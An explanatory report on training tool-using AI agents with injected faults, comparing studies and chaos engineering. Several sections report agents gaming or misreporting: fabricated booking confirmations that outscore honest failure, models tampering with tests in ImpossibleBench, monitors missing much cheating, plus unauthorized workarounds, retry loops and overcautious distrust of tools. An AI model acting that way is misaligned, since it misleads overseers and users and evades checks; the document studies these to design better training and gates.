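**Correlated sampling** makes related faults occur together more often. During an outage, for example, a service may respond slowly, time out and return errors together. Suppose 10% of training rollouts simulate an outage by drawing each of four fault settings from its top tenth, and the rest draw each setting independently. All four settings are then extreme in about 10% of rollouts, compared with 0.01% if every rollout drew them independently. The independent rollouts still give the agent practice with slow tools that otherwise work.

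Robotics has similar dependencies. *Physical AI* recommends stating them explicitly, such as the link between a material's appearance and its friction. Muratore and colleagues describe a stack of simulated cubes. If the simulator resizes each cube separately, it also has to move the neighboring cubes so that they don't overlap or lose contact. They also note that engineers can estimate from measurements how physical settings vary together. Operators could do the same for tool faults from their logs, though silent faults would again be missing.

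In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues cap random faults at five per rollout and two in a row on the same tool, so the next call to a tool after two consecutive failures works unless the scenario blocks that tool permanently.

The cap also weakens the link between the fault rate and difficulty. Without it, a rollout with 12 calls would average about five faults at a 40% fault rate and nearly ten at 80%, but the cap allows no more than five. ADR could keep raising the rate with little effect except to make the faults come earlier.

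A cap on the number of faults doesn't guarantee that the task remains solvable, either. In the time-limit example, five timeouts and 20-second replies would take 350 seconds, which exceeds the 240-second limit. The trainer could instead cap the total delay from all faults at 190 seconds, which always leaves the 50 seconds that the ten normal calls need.

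## Can too many training faults teach the wrong expectations?

Too many faults can harm training even when every task stays solvable. The agent may succeed so rarely that it learns little, or it may learn well but come to expect far more tool failures than occur in deployment, and so distrust tools that work. Experiments have shown the first harm. The second follows from probability theory, but no published experiment appears to have measured it directly in agents that call tools.

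### When faults remove the learning signal

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip by searching for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A plan succeeds only if it obeys common-sense rules, such as not inventing hotels, and meets the customer's requirements, such as a budget. In separate training runs, each tool call failed with a fixed probability between 0 and 10%, and a failed call returned a message that the tool was not available. The researchers then tested every agent with working tools.

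After training without faults and with the same reward, the model completed 48.2% of the test tasks. Fault rates up to 5% made little difference to the final success rate. At 10%, training was slower and less steady, and the agent did clearly worse on every measure.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of reward, and a rough calculation shows how large the shortage could be. The agent earned one point for obeying all the common-sense rules, one for meeting all the customer's requirements and another for doing both. Before reinforcement learning, about 32% of its plans earned at least one point. The example plans it had learned from used about nine tool calls each. The calculation assumes that a single fault always ruins a plan.

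| Fault rate | Rollouts with at least one fault | Groups of eight with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% |
| 10% | 62% | 35% |

The real losses were probably smaller, because a retry would have worked nine times out of ten. But the error message suggested that the tool was permanently unavailable, so an agent that believed it had no reason to retry.

Even in this worst case, about two-thirds of the groups would still have provided a signal at the start, so the faults would have slowed learning without stopping it. Every run made the same five passes through 1,000 tasks, so a longer run at 10% might have caught up. The experiment also can't distinguish slow learning from a bad habit, such as finishing a plan without the information a failed tool should have supplied.

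A second experiment by the same team makes a shortage of reward a more plausible explanation. With no faults, a model trained only on the hardest trips completed 25.9% of the test tasks, compared with 49.9% for one trained on a mixture of easy and hard trips. Successful plans were too rare in the hard set for the model to learn even the common-sense rules well.

The 10% figure is not a general limit. NoisyAgent also did badly with noise in every rollout, but Bench2Robust's 40% fault rate didn't lower the smaller model's score on clean tasks. Bench2Robust included clean rollouts and capped faults, while Wu and colleagues did neither. The limit probably also depends on the model's skill, the number of tool calls in a task and whether the agent knows to retry.

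### A warning sign means less when faults are rare

In Bench2Robust's training setting, silent faults affect 14% of calls: 5% return partial data, 4% stale values and 5% factual errors. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe this setting as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

Suppose that silent faults corrupt only 0.1% of replies in deployment. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a surprisingly low price, appears on 90% of corrupted replies and 5% of sound ones. These three numbers are assumptions, and only the 14% comes from Bench2Robust. If c is the share of replies that are corrupted, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reply with a warning sign really is wrong:

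P(corrupted | warning) = 0.9c / [0.9c + 0.05(1 − c)]

| Per 100,000 replies | Training | Deployment (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted replies | 14,000 | 100 |
| Corrupted replies with a warning sign | 12,600 | 90 |
| Sound replies with a warning sign | 4,300 | 4,995 |
| **Chance that a warning is right** | **75%** | **2%** |

An agent that learned to treat every warning as an error would be right three times out of four in training but wrong 98% of the time in deployment, even though the warning is equally informative in both settings. In a deployed task with 12 calls and no corruption, the agent would still see at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

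The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. If it hands the task to a human, it loses the whole task. If it looks the price up again, it wastes one call. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the harm of checking. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as making a check, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of warnings are right, which is true in training but not in deployment. If missing an error is 100 times as bad, checking is worthwhile in both. An agent could therefore be right to double-check before issuing a refund, even if the same habit would be wasteful before reporting the weather.

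Bench2Robust's reward would teach this habit. The reward for a successful rollout drops by 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth, while a failed task receives at least 0.7 less than one finished promptly. If an unnoticed error makes the task fail, an extra check raises the expected reward whenever more than about 3% of warnings are right. At 75%, the agent should always check. If training had used the assumed deployment rate, the same reward would have discouraged checking.

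Explicit errors mostly avoid this problem, because an error message is good evidence of a fault however rare faults are.

### Do trained agents show signs of excessive caution?

NoisyAgent's agents write much more after training with noise. Chen, Cai and colleagues counted the average tool calls and tokens per task for Qwen3-8B on shop tasks, excluding the model's reasoning from output tokens.

| Test | Training | Tool calls | Output tokens | Reasoning tokens |
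|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 7.1 | 1,931 | 7,091 |
| Clean | GSPO, no noise | 7.4 | 1,982 | 7,265 |
| Clean | NoisyAgent | 6.7 | 3,923 | 7,534 |
| Noisy | None | 13.9 | 2,014 | 10,897 |
| Noisy | GSPO, no noise | 13.7 | 2,180 | 11,012 |
| Noisy | NoisyAgent | 11.4 | 4,248 | 10,964 |

On clean tasks, NoisyAgent produced twice as much output as the untrained model. It wrote almost as much with working tools as with faulty ones, which could be a sign of needless caution. But an agent that distrusted its tools should check their answers more often, and this one made slightly fewer tool calls. Chen, Cai and colleagues interpret the longer messages as clearer communication that may save some tool calls. The agent may also have learned to confirm more details with customers, since its training included vague and contradictory ones. Token counts can't distinguish between these explanations,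 so someone would have to read the extra text and count the unnecessary confirmations.

Bench2Robust's full system, which combines training with written recovery advice, also uses more tokens on clean tasks. Most of the increase comes with the advice.

| Qwen3-4B | Clean | Faults, original tools | Faults, alternative tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88,000 tokens, 11.9 steps | 70,000 tokens, 10.3 steps | 67,000 tokens, 9.9 steps |
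| Untrained, with advice | 103,000 tokens, 12.2 steps | 110,000 tokens, 12.8 steps | 123,000 tokens, 12.5 steps |
| Trained, with advice | 105,000 tokens, 12.3 steps | 117,000 tokens, 13.4 steps | 108,000 tokens, 11.7 steps |

The advice adds 15,000 tokens to a clean task, and the training adds only 2,000 more. If the count includes the instructions that the model rereads at every step, about 1,200 tokens of advice would be enough to explain the first increase. The number of steps hardly changes, so there is little sign of repeated checking. The untrained model uses fewer tokens on tasks with faults than on clean ones, probably because it gives up sooner, so low token use is not always a good sign.

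Neither method noticeably lowered success on clean tasks, which is also evidence against serious harm. Bench2Robust's results at milder fault rates are more informative, because they test an agent with fewer faults than it trained on. At a fault rate of 40%, the full system completed 43.8% of tasks, 22 points more than the untrained model. At 5%, it completed 62.2%, 9 points more than the untrained model. The benefit shrank as faults became rarer, but it didn't turn into a loss. However, some of the lead came from the advice, and a 5% fault rate is still high for a well-run service.

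An agent's success rate would fall if it rejected good data or gave up on working tools, but would barely change if it checked everything twice and then finished correctly. A better test would give the agent correct but surprising tool replies, such as a genuine 70% discount, and measure how often it rejects or rechecks them.

*Agent-Reflex* found a less favorable result when it reproduced NoisyAgent's training and tested the model on other clean benchmarks. The model averaged 35.6% on BFCL, a general test of tool calling, compared with 40.4% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On one group of simpler calls, the score fell from 90.2% to 65.4%. The paper didn't include a matching model trained without noise, so the loss may have come from specializing in customer service rather than from the faults. The paper's own agent also trained with some faults and scored 88.8% on those simpler calls, which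 shows that the loss is avoidable.

### The robotics precedent

Roboticists have long worried about policies that prepare for conditions they will rarely meet. Muratore and colleagues discuss distributionally robust optimization, which looks for the policy that does best in the worst plausible world:

maximize over θ the minimum, over p in A, of E_p[J(θ, ξ)]

A is the ambiguity set, which contains the distributions the designer considers plausible. One version includes every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the best estimate. Muratore and colleagues explain that this restriction prevents overly conservative policies. Without it, the policy would have to prepare for far-fetched conditions at the expense of ordinary ones.

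The same reasoning applies to the warning signs. If the plausible corruption rates run up to 14%, the agent should plan for 14% and check every warning. If they stop at 0.2%, at most 3.5% of warnings are right, and checking is no longer worthwhile when missing an error is 20 times as bad as making a check.

ADR maximizes average performance, so it should produce milder caution than worst-case training would. But as its ranges widen, harsh conditions make up more of that average. The TOCABI robot's results fit this concern, because it followed speed commands less accurately after training on the widest ranges than on the middle ones. Caution is only one possible reason, though, and a robot's physical limits may not be a good guide to how language models respond to odd data.

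### Practice with faults without expecting them everywhere

Clean rollouts and caps are the simplest remedies. They work well against a lack of reward, because the agent can still succeed often, but they only partly correct its expectations. The table applies the same assumed warning sign to several versions of Bench2Robust's setting, with 12 calls per rollout and no blocked tools. It ignores the limit on consecutive failures.

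| Training mixture | Replies corrupted | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in every rollout, no cap | 14% | 75% |
| Half the rollouts clean, no cap | 7% | 58% |
| Half clean, at most five faults in the rest | 6% | 54% |
| Half clean, at most two faults in the rest | 3% | 35% |
| Assumed deployment | 0.1% | 2% |

To reach 0.1% with clean rollouts alone, the trainer would have to keep 139 of every 140 rollouts clean. The exact share of rollouts with faults may matter less for learning to recover. *Agent-Reflex* used faults in two of every eight rollouts during reinforcement learning, and varying that share changed its results little.

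A target distribution, as in self-paced training, would stop the fault rate from rising past its expected value. But realistic rates give the agent very little practice at recovery. At 0.1%, only about three of the 256 rollouts in a Bench2Robust training step would contain a corrupted reply. A trainer could have the agent practice recovery at high rates first, then finish near the target. Bench2Robust's curriculum does the reverse, ending with its harshest phase. The agent might forget some of its recovery skills during the milder phase, so the trainer would need to keep testing them.

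The target doesn't have to be exact, because an operator only needs to know whether the true rate of corrupted replies is above or below the point where checking becomes worthwhile. Given the assumed warning sign, and if a missed error is 20 times as bad as having to make a check, that point is about 0.3% of replies.

Another remedy is to let the agent infer the current fault rate. OpenAI's robot hand used its memory to adapt to its surroundings during a rollout, and a language-model agent can use the earlier replies in its context. Suppose half of the agent's training rollouts are clean and half follow Bench2Robust's setting, where 26% of calls return an explicit error. A warning on the first reply is right 58% of the time. After five replies without an explicit error, the rollout is probably clean, and a new warning is right only 32% of the time. After ten such replies, it is right 11%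 of the time.

This inference can also mislead the agent. Clean training rollouts never contain an injected error, so a single timeout means that the rollout is faulty, and the next warning is right 75% of the time. In deployment, a service may time out occasionally even though all its data are correct. An agent that learned the training pattern would then become suspicious for no good reason. The trainer could weaken the link between timeouts and incorrect data by drawing separate rates for explicit and silent faults in each rollout, including rates close to zero.

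Muratore and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that makes a similar estimate. It infers its physical conditions from its recent movements and passes the result to its policy. In another project they describe, a policy with full access to the simulator's settings relied on them too heavily and became brittle, so the researchers limited how much of that information it received. An agent that relied on a numerical estimate of its tools' reliability could have the same weakness.

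Bench2Robust's recovery advice tracks how often tasks succeed after an error but doesn't track how often errors occur. An operator could also count the faults. If the count started at 14 faults in 100 calls, to match training, 900 more calls without a fault would lower the estimated fault rate from 14% to 14 in 1,000, or 1.4%.

### How often do tools fail?

Trainers could also base their fault rates on observed failures. *Agent-Reflex* ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. That is much higher than the 5% fault rate in the earlier self-paced example, but it includes errors caused by the agents' own mistakes.

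The researchers sorted the errors into eight families without saying who caused them. The last column below is a judgment based on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | The service |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Unclear |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Usually the service |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | Often a wrong identifier from the agent |
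| Invalid argument | 10.2% | The agent |
| Other failed operation | 8.3% | Unclear |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Unclear |
| Network connection | 0.3% | The service |

If agents caused all the missing-resource and invalid-argument errors, they caused about 5,100 of the 24,510 errors, and excluding those leaves an error rate of about 11%. If they also caused all the permission and rate-limit errors, by attempting forbidden actions or calling too often, they caused about 10,600, and the remaining rate is about 8%. These estimates are rough, partly because one error can belong to several families.

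Even the lower figure comes from benchmarks, not deployed services. Test servers may be less reliable than services with paying customers, or they may fail more often when many agents use them at once. An operator's own logs would be a better guide, as long as the operator separates the agent's mistakes from the tool's failures, since the two call for different responses.

*Agent-Reflex* used the observed errors to choose which faults to inject, but not how often to inject them. To build the training data, the researchers replaced 20% of tool replies with faults, spread evenly over the eight families so that the agent would get enough practice with rare ones. Network errors made up 0.3% of the observed errors but about an eighth of the injected faults. This is a reasonable way to teach recovery, but it gives the agent a distorted picture of which faults are common.

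The count also includes only replies that reported an error, so an operator can't use it to estimate the silent corruption rate in the warning-sign example. That would require comparing a random sample of replies with a trusted source. If 0.1% of replies were corrupted, a sample of 1,000 would contain no corrupted replies 37% of the time. The operator would need about 3,000 uncorrupted replies in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

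## What do agents learn when tools fail constantly or permanently?

An agent whose tools keep failing can persist, look for a way around the fault or give up. Each response is sometimes right, but a reward for completing the task never favors giving up, even when the task is impossible. In one experiment, training made an agent give up less often after temporary errors. There is little evidence that training has taught agents when to stop. No published experiment appears to have tested whether fault training makes unauthorized workarounds more likely.

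### When is another retry worthwhile?

Suppose a tool has just failed, and half of such faults are transient. A retry works 80% of the time for a transient fault and never for a persistent one. A substitute tool works 60% of the time. The agent earns 10 points for completing the task and 4 for an honest stop, in which it reports the failure and hands the task to a human. It loses 1 point for the delay of each retry and 2 points for trying the substitute.

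The table gives the expected score for each choice, assuming that the agent chooses well afterward.

| Situation | Retry | Switch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool has failed once | **6.4** | 6.2 | 4 |
| A retry has failed too | 5.2 | **5.6** | 4 |
| The substitute has also failed | 3.8 | – | **4** |

The first retry has a 40% chance of working. If it fails, the chance that the fault is transient drops from 50% to 17%, and the next retry has only a 13% chance of working. The substitute is then the better choice. If the substitute also fails, another retry is worth 0.13 × 10 + 0.87 × 4 − 1 = 3.8 points, slightly less than stopping.

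More generally, if stopping earns s points, and a retry deducts c points and works with probability q, one more retry is worthwhile when q(10 − s) > c. With the numbers above, q must be more than about 17%.

A reward for completion alone sets both s and c to zero, so a retry is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of working. If it has none, retrying and stopping both earn zero reward, and training does not favor the honest stop. If a made-up booking confirmation gets past the verifier 1% of the time, lying earns a higher average reward than admitting failure.

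A penalty for extra calls helps only if it also applies to failed rollouts. Bench2Robust penalizes long rollouts only when they succeed, so an agent that fails after a long rollout can get as much reward as one that stops promptly. Its penalty for repetition is the closest it comes to rewarding an agent for stopping. Three identical calls halve the reward and a fourth removes it, so an agent that stops in time keeps its partial credit.

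Too much credit for stopping encourages agents to stop too early. If an honest stop earned 7 points in the example, the agent should retry once and never try the substitute. At 8 points, it should stop after the first error. Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping to avoid this problem.

### Useful persistence and retry loops

Zhou and colleagues found that an agent can become more persistent without training on a failed call. Their method, ToolRL-DR, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 tool-calling examples. They had added typos, decoy tools and misleading tool descriptions to these examples, but no runtime errors. In the runtime test, the agent got full credit if it made the correct call after the first one failed.

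A model trained in the same way on unaltered examples was 31.5 points less accurate with runtime errors than with working tools. ToolRL-DR reduced this gap by about 27%, to 23.1 points. A version that kept half the examples unaltered had a gap of 23.2 points.

The comparison looks different when it includes the original model.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, working tools | Accuracy, first call fails |
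|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Trained to imitate unaltered examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, unaltered examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples (ToolRL-DR) | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The original model's gap was 23.7 points, almost the same as ToolRL-DR's. Training on unaltered examples made the model worse at handling errors, and altering them mostly prevented this. The imitation-trained model almost never recovered from errors, perhaps because it had seen only correct calls.

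Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying. They tested 199 tasks with six kinds of runtime error each, for a total of 1,194 runs. When trained on unaltered examples, the model gave up without making another call in 380 runs and made a wrong call in 428. With ToolRL-DR, it gave up in about 240 and made a wrong call in about 462.

Persistence is a plausible explanation, but the counts would look much the same if training had made the model more likely to call a tool in any situation. The test also couldn't show any harm from persistence, because every fault cleared after one call. An agent earned full credit for calling the tool again even after an access-denied error, though in practice it should often stop there.

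Persistence doesn't help when a call cannot work. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to cancel a flight after the passenger has checked in. The tool returns an error because it can cancel only open bookings. The agent invents an option to force the cancellation, the tool rejects it, and the agent keeps sending the same call until the conversation fails.

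Zhang and colleagues measured how often models completed a task after at least one failed call, with up to 20 retries allowed per error. Across four groups of tasks, Qwen3-8B recovered 17 to 23% of the time, Qwen3-32B 32 to 41%, and Claude Sonnet 4 40 to 57%. Many of the errors were the agent's own mistakes, such as an invalid argument, so the agent had to change the call rather than repeat it.

The training method Fission-GRPO adds an error message to each of the model's own failed calls and has the model make several new attempts from that point. Qwen3-8B's average recovery rate was 20% before training, 37% after ordinary GRPO and 43% after Fission-GRPO, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

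Overall accuracy was also higher when error messages described the particular mistake. It was 42.8% with ordinary GRPO, 44.0% when every added message was the same general warning, and 46.8% when the messages were specific. An agent trained on constant but uninformative errors may therefore learn less about recovery than one that can find out what went wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also describe agents that get stuck in futile trial and error on their benchmark, ToolMaze. They measure waste with a recovery cost, which is 50% if an agent uses eight calls to finish after a fault when four would have been enough. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 49% for transient explicit faults and 72% for persistent ones. But every failed rollout is scored as 100%, whether the agent made 20 useless calls or gave up after one, so we can't tell from these averages how much of the increase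 came from retry loops.

Training can produce repetition too. Bench2Robust normally uses a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior. Chen and colleagues found that without this penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds and the repetition rate rose above 80%. The reward is unlikely to have encouraged this, because a rollout with four identical calls earned nothing. Unstable training is a more likely cause. The study had no matching run with working tools, so it is unclear whether the faults contributed.

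### Learning when to stop

Zhu and colleagues studied whether agents stop when a persistent fault blocks the only route to a solution. With ordinary instructions, the nine models they tested responded correctly to a persistent explicit fault 8 to 17% of the time. On tasks with a direct substitute for the broken tool, the models responded correctly 45 to 69% of the time.

The instructions explain part of the difference. The ordinary version told agents to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping. The version that warned about tool failures also told agents to stop and explain if no available tool could do the job. Those few sentences raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate on the single-route tasks from 8% to 37%, but the model still got most of these cases wrong.

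Larger models may not solve the problem on their own. Among the six open models in the study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point gain in success without faults but only a 5-point gain in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to establish a general rule.

Bench2Robust adds impossible tasks late in training to try to teach agents to stop. Agents handed over to a human in 23.7% of rollouts before these tasks appeared and 33.3% afterward. Chen and colleagues use this figure only to monitor training, not to measure correct stopping.

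The increase could mean several things. Suppose a quarter of the later tasks were impossible, as in the final phase. If the agent still handed over 23.7% of the solvable tasks, it must have handed over about 62% of the impossible ones. Telling the two apart would be useful, but the agent might have done so from the beginning, before it had met any impossible tasks in training. The agent could also have handed over a third of both kinds, in which case it had become more likely to give up but no better at recognizing impossible tasks.

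The agent probably didn't learn to stop correctly from the reward. A handover on an impossible task earns partial credit at most, and Bench2Robust compares it with clean attempts at the same task. Suppose five of the eight clean attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other three and all eight blocked attempts earn 0. Each blocked attempt then has an advantage of −0.67, so training would make a handover less likely even if the agent stopped at the right moment.

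The main encouragement to stop is the written advice to hand over a task only after exhausting retries and substitutes. Chen and colleagues also end the last phase early if the agent keeps handing over too many tasks. This limits the damage from excessive caution but doesn't teach the agent which tasks to keep. Their main tests included only solvable tasks, so the results don't show whether the trained agent stops at the right time.

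A trainer could reward stopping only on impossible tasks. Bench2Robust's software selects which routes to block, so the trainer can tell which tasks are impossible. The size of the reward would still matter. Suppose a quarter of the tasks were impossible and a correct stop earned 1, the same as a completed task. An agent that always stopped would earn an average of 0.25, and an agent that never stopped would have to complete more than a third of the solvable tasks to do better. If a correct stop earned 0.4, the agent that never stopped would have to complete only about 13% of them.

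Grouping clean and faulty rollouts separately, as NoisyAgent does, would also keep successful clean attempts from making a correct stop look like a failure.

### Permitted and unauthorized workarounds

When an agent's order-lookup tool stops working, the agent could find the order with another tool it has permission to use, which is what trainers want. It could instead invent the order's status, or get the information through an account it has no permission to use. A verifier that checks only the final answer might accept all three.

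Vuddanti and colleagues' results suggest that training on recoveries can help reduce false reports. Unauthorized actions are a separate problem, because an agent that broke the rules to get an answer can still give a true report.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies what agents do when they cannot finish a task honestly. It changes the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification or tampering with the tests. The agents are told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests are wrong.

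On realistic tasks with several files, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one test expected the wrong result, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated in only 2.9% of simpler programming problems with one wrong test.

Some models cheated much less when they had a clear way to stop. The main experiment required agents to continue for a fixed number of turns. When agents could instead end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating fell much less.

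Allowing several submissions helped agents with solvable tasks but also led to more cheating on impossible ones. Averaged over all the models, success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%.

These results come from models more than a year old, and a contradictory test differs from a broken tool. Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show which part of training caused the cheating. Neither their results nor the fault-training experiments link the cheating to training with tool faults. Bench2Robust's simulated shop is a poor place to look for unauthorized access, because the agent can call only the tools it has been given.

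If a trainer blocks every permitted route and rewards only completion, an agent can earn the full reward only by taking an unauthorized route that the verifier accepts.

### What should a gate measure?

A gate that measures only success doesn't distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks with faults, including 25 impossible tasks, and each completes 45. The first reports that it couldn't finish the other 55, while the second claims to have finished all 100. Both have a success rate of 45%.

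A gate for severe faults should therefore record several other things:

| Measure | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Success when a retry or substitute can work, counted separately | Good at retrying but unable to switch, or the reverse |
| Share of solvable tasks the agent hands over | Giving up too soon |
| Share of impossible tasks on which it stops and reports the failure | Not recognizing when to stop |
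| Identical calls after a persistent error | Retry loops |
| False claims of success | Fabrication |
| Actions outside the agent's permissions | Unauthorized workarounds |

A trainer should set a separate limit for each of these measures, because averaging them into one score could let a high success rate hide unauthorized actions. Some measures also need more tests than a success rate does. If an agent commits no violations in 25 impossible tasks, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11%.

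Violations can also be hard to detect. In ImpossibleBench, language model monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on the simpler problems but only 42 to 65% on the realistic tasks. If a monitor catches half of all violations, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of about 10%. For unauthorized access, a log of the accounts and files the agent used would be more reliable than another model's judgment.

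## How do engineers escalate failures in live systems?

Engineers who run online services also inject faults and escalate them in stages, but they do it while customers are using the service, a practice they call chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam et al., 2017) defines it as experimenting on a distributed system (many programs on many machines) to build confidence that it can cope with turbulent conditions in live use.

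At Netflix, a program called Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, and engineers learned to design services that could lose a server. A second program, Latency Monkey, delayed or failed a service's replies to every program that called it. Andrus, Gopalani and Schmaus (2014) explain in *FIT* that Latency Monkey could hurt customers and that developers were wary of using it. Their replacement, FIT (failure injection testing), marks individual requests so that a fault affects only those. Engineers usually begin with one test account or device, then a small percentage of live requests, and gradually raise the share to 100% if the system keeps handling the fault.

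### The parts of an experiment

The steady state is a measurable output that shows the system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers successfully start each second. *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a payment system that handles 300 transactions a second with a 99% success rate and a 500-millisecond round trip.

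The hypothesis is that the steady state will continue despite a particular fault. Another of AWS's examples is that if 20% of the machines in a group go down, 99% of requests will still get a reply within 100 milliseconds. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of chaos engineering, concludes that teams should set their hypotheses before the experiment starts.

The blast radius is the share of users or machines that an experiment can harm. A stop condition ends the experiment when a measurement crosses a set limit. In AWS's fault-injection service, engineers attach the stop condition to an alarm based on the steady state, and they cannot resume a stopped experiment.

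### One experiment from start to finish

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) using the example of a bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, people should still be able to watch videos, though they may have to find their place again. In the example, the program that calls the bookmarks service runs on 180 servers.

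1. ChAP creates two small copies of that program, with two servers each.
2. It randomly assigns 1% of users to a control group and another 1% to an experimental group, and sends each group's requests to its own copy.
3. It makes every call to the bookmarks service fail for the experimental group only.
4. It receives counts of successful and failed video starts every second, and stops early if customers are suffering too much.
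5. At the end, it removes the fault and the extra servers, and a statistical program compares the groups.

ChAP runs experiments only from 9 to 5 on weekdays and limits concurrent experiments to a combined 5% of traffic in any region.

In a real experiment, ChAP delayed one kind of call by about 900 milliseconds. A program has a limited pool of threads, ten by default, and each thread waits for one call at a time. The slow calls filled the pool, so the program rejected new calls and used a default response instead. It then stopped trying the slow service for a while. The program's timeout was much longer than almost any normal call needed, and the solution was to shorten it.

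ChAP sends the affected users to separate servers so that the failure occurs at full scale on those servers while only 1% of users are exposed to it. Suppose each server makes 40 of these calls a second and a normal call takes 50 milliseconds. On average, two threads are busy (40 × 0.05). With the extra delay, each separate server would need 38 threads (40 × 0.95) but has only ten. If ChAP had instead spread the affected users over all 180 servers, the average would have risen only to about 2.4 busy threads per server, and the problem would have stayed hidden.

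### Enlarging the experiment

Netflix's papers don't give the numbers for a full series of escalating tests, so the table continues the thread example with invented stages. The team moves to the next stage only after the system passes the current one, and changes either the share of users or the delay each time.

| Stage | Users affected | Added delay | Threads needed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
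| 1 | One test account | 100 ms | About 2 | Include more users |
| 2 | 1% | 100 ms | 6 | Lengthen the delay |
| 3 | 1% | 900 ms | 38 | Stop, cut the timeout to 200 ms and repeat |
| 4 | 1% | 900 ms | 8 | Include more users |
| 5 | 5% | 900 ms | 8 | Keep as a regular test |

When ChAP's companion program, Monocle, generates delay experiments, it chooses one delay that brings the reply just under the timeout and another 5% longer than the timeout. Because the effect of latency changes abruptly, this wastes fewer tests than ADR's small, equal steps would.

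The share of users also has to be large enough. In *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, Hochstein (2018) explains that injecting too much failure hurts customers needlessly, while injecting too little can't reveal whether there is a weakness. Suppose 0.05% of attempts to start a video normally fail, and a fault doubles that rate. With 10,000 attempts in each group, we would expect 5 failures without the fault and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group, we would expect 50 and 100, a clear difference.

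A chaos experiment passes when engineers find no harmful difference between the control and experimental groups, so an experiment that is too small will usually pass even if the fault does harm. Too small a sample can also let NoisyAgent's gate open by chance.

Small groups also make stop conditions less reliable. Basiri and colleagues found that a single device failing repeatedly could trigger a false alarm, and had to raise the limits on error counts substantially. Overall metrics can also hide harm to a small group. If one rare brand of television stopped working completely, the total number of video starts would barely change.

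### How does this compare with ADR?

| | Chaos engineering | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | A test account or a small share of users | One calibrated environment |
| **Gate** | No harmful difference from a control group | A high enough average score at a boundary |
| **After a pass** | Engineers may enlarge the experiment | The algorithm moves the boundary outward |
| **After a failure** | The fault stops and people repair the system | The range narrows and the policy keeps training |
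| **What improves** | Code and settings | The policy's weights |
| **Reason for starting small** | To protect users | To keep the task learnable |

AWS advises engineers not to run an experiment if they know the system will fail, because they would learn nothing new. An agent in training, however, needs some failures to learn from, so a trainer who stopped at the first sign of harm would remove useful practice.

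They also choose a different order. ADR starts with easy conditions, while Monocle gives priority to calls whose failure could do the most damage. It scores each call by multiplying four numbers:

- 100 for a call with a protective wrapper (code that can supply a default response), or 1 for a bare network call
- 0, 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on how often incoming requests trigger the call
- one plus the number of retries
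- the number of other components linked to the call

Monocle gives a score of 100 × 100 × 2 × 1 = 20,000 to a wrapped call that 5% of requests trigger and that has one retry and one linked component. It then multiplies the score by 3 for a failure, 2 for a delay just under the timeout or 1 for a delay beyond it. It skips experiments that it classifies as unsafe, such as failing a call that has no fallback. If an experiment fails, Monocle does not run it again until a person has looked at the result, whereas ADR continues without anyone finding out why the policy failed.

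Both methods can miss faults that their designers didn't include. Basiri and colleagues describe a system that handled a service's failure well when the injected fault was an error. In a later incident, the fault was instead that none of the service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. Irpan made a similar point about robot simulators that leave out magnetism. FIT can inject only errors and delays, so Netflix's experiments also reveal little about silent faults.

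### A larger blast radius is not always a harder lesson

If the bookmarks service fails for 10% of viewers instead of 1%, more people lose their place, but each affected viewer has the same experience. A longer delay changes what each affected viewer experiences. In agent training, the corresponding settings are the share of rollouts that contain faults (the reach) and the fault rate within those rollouts (the intensity).

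Suppose a task needs ten calls, and the agent succeeds exactly when no fault occurs. In both mixtures below, 4% of all calls fail.

| | Wide and mild | Narrow and severe |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with faults | 40% | 10% |
| Fault rate in those rollouts | 10% | 40% |
| Success in those rollouts | 35% | 0.6% |
| Success across all rollouts | 74% | 90% |
| Faulty groups of eight with no success | 3% | 95% |

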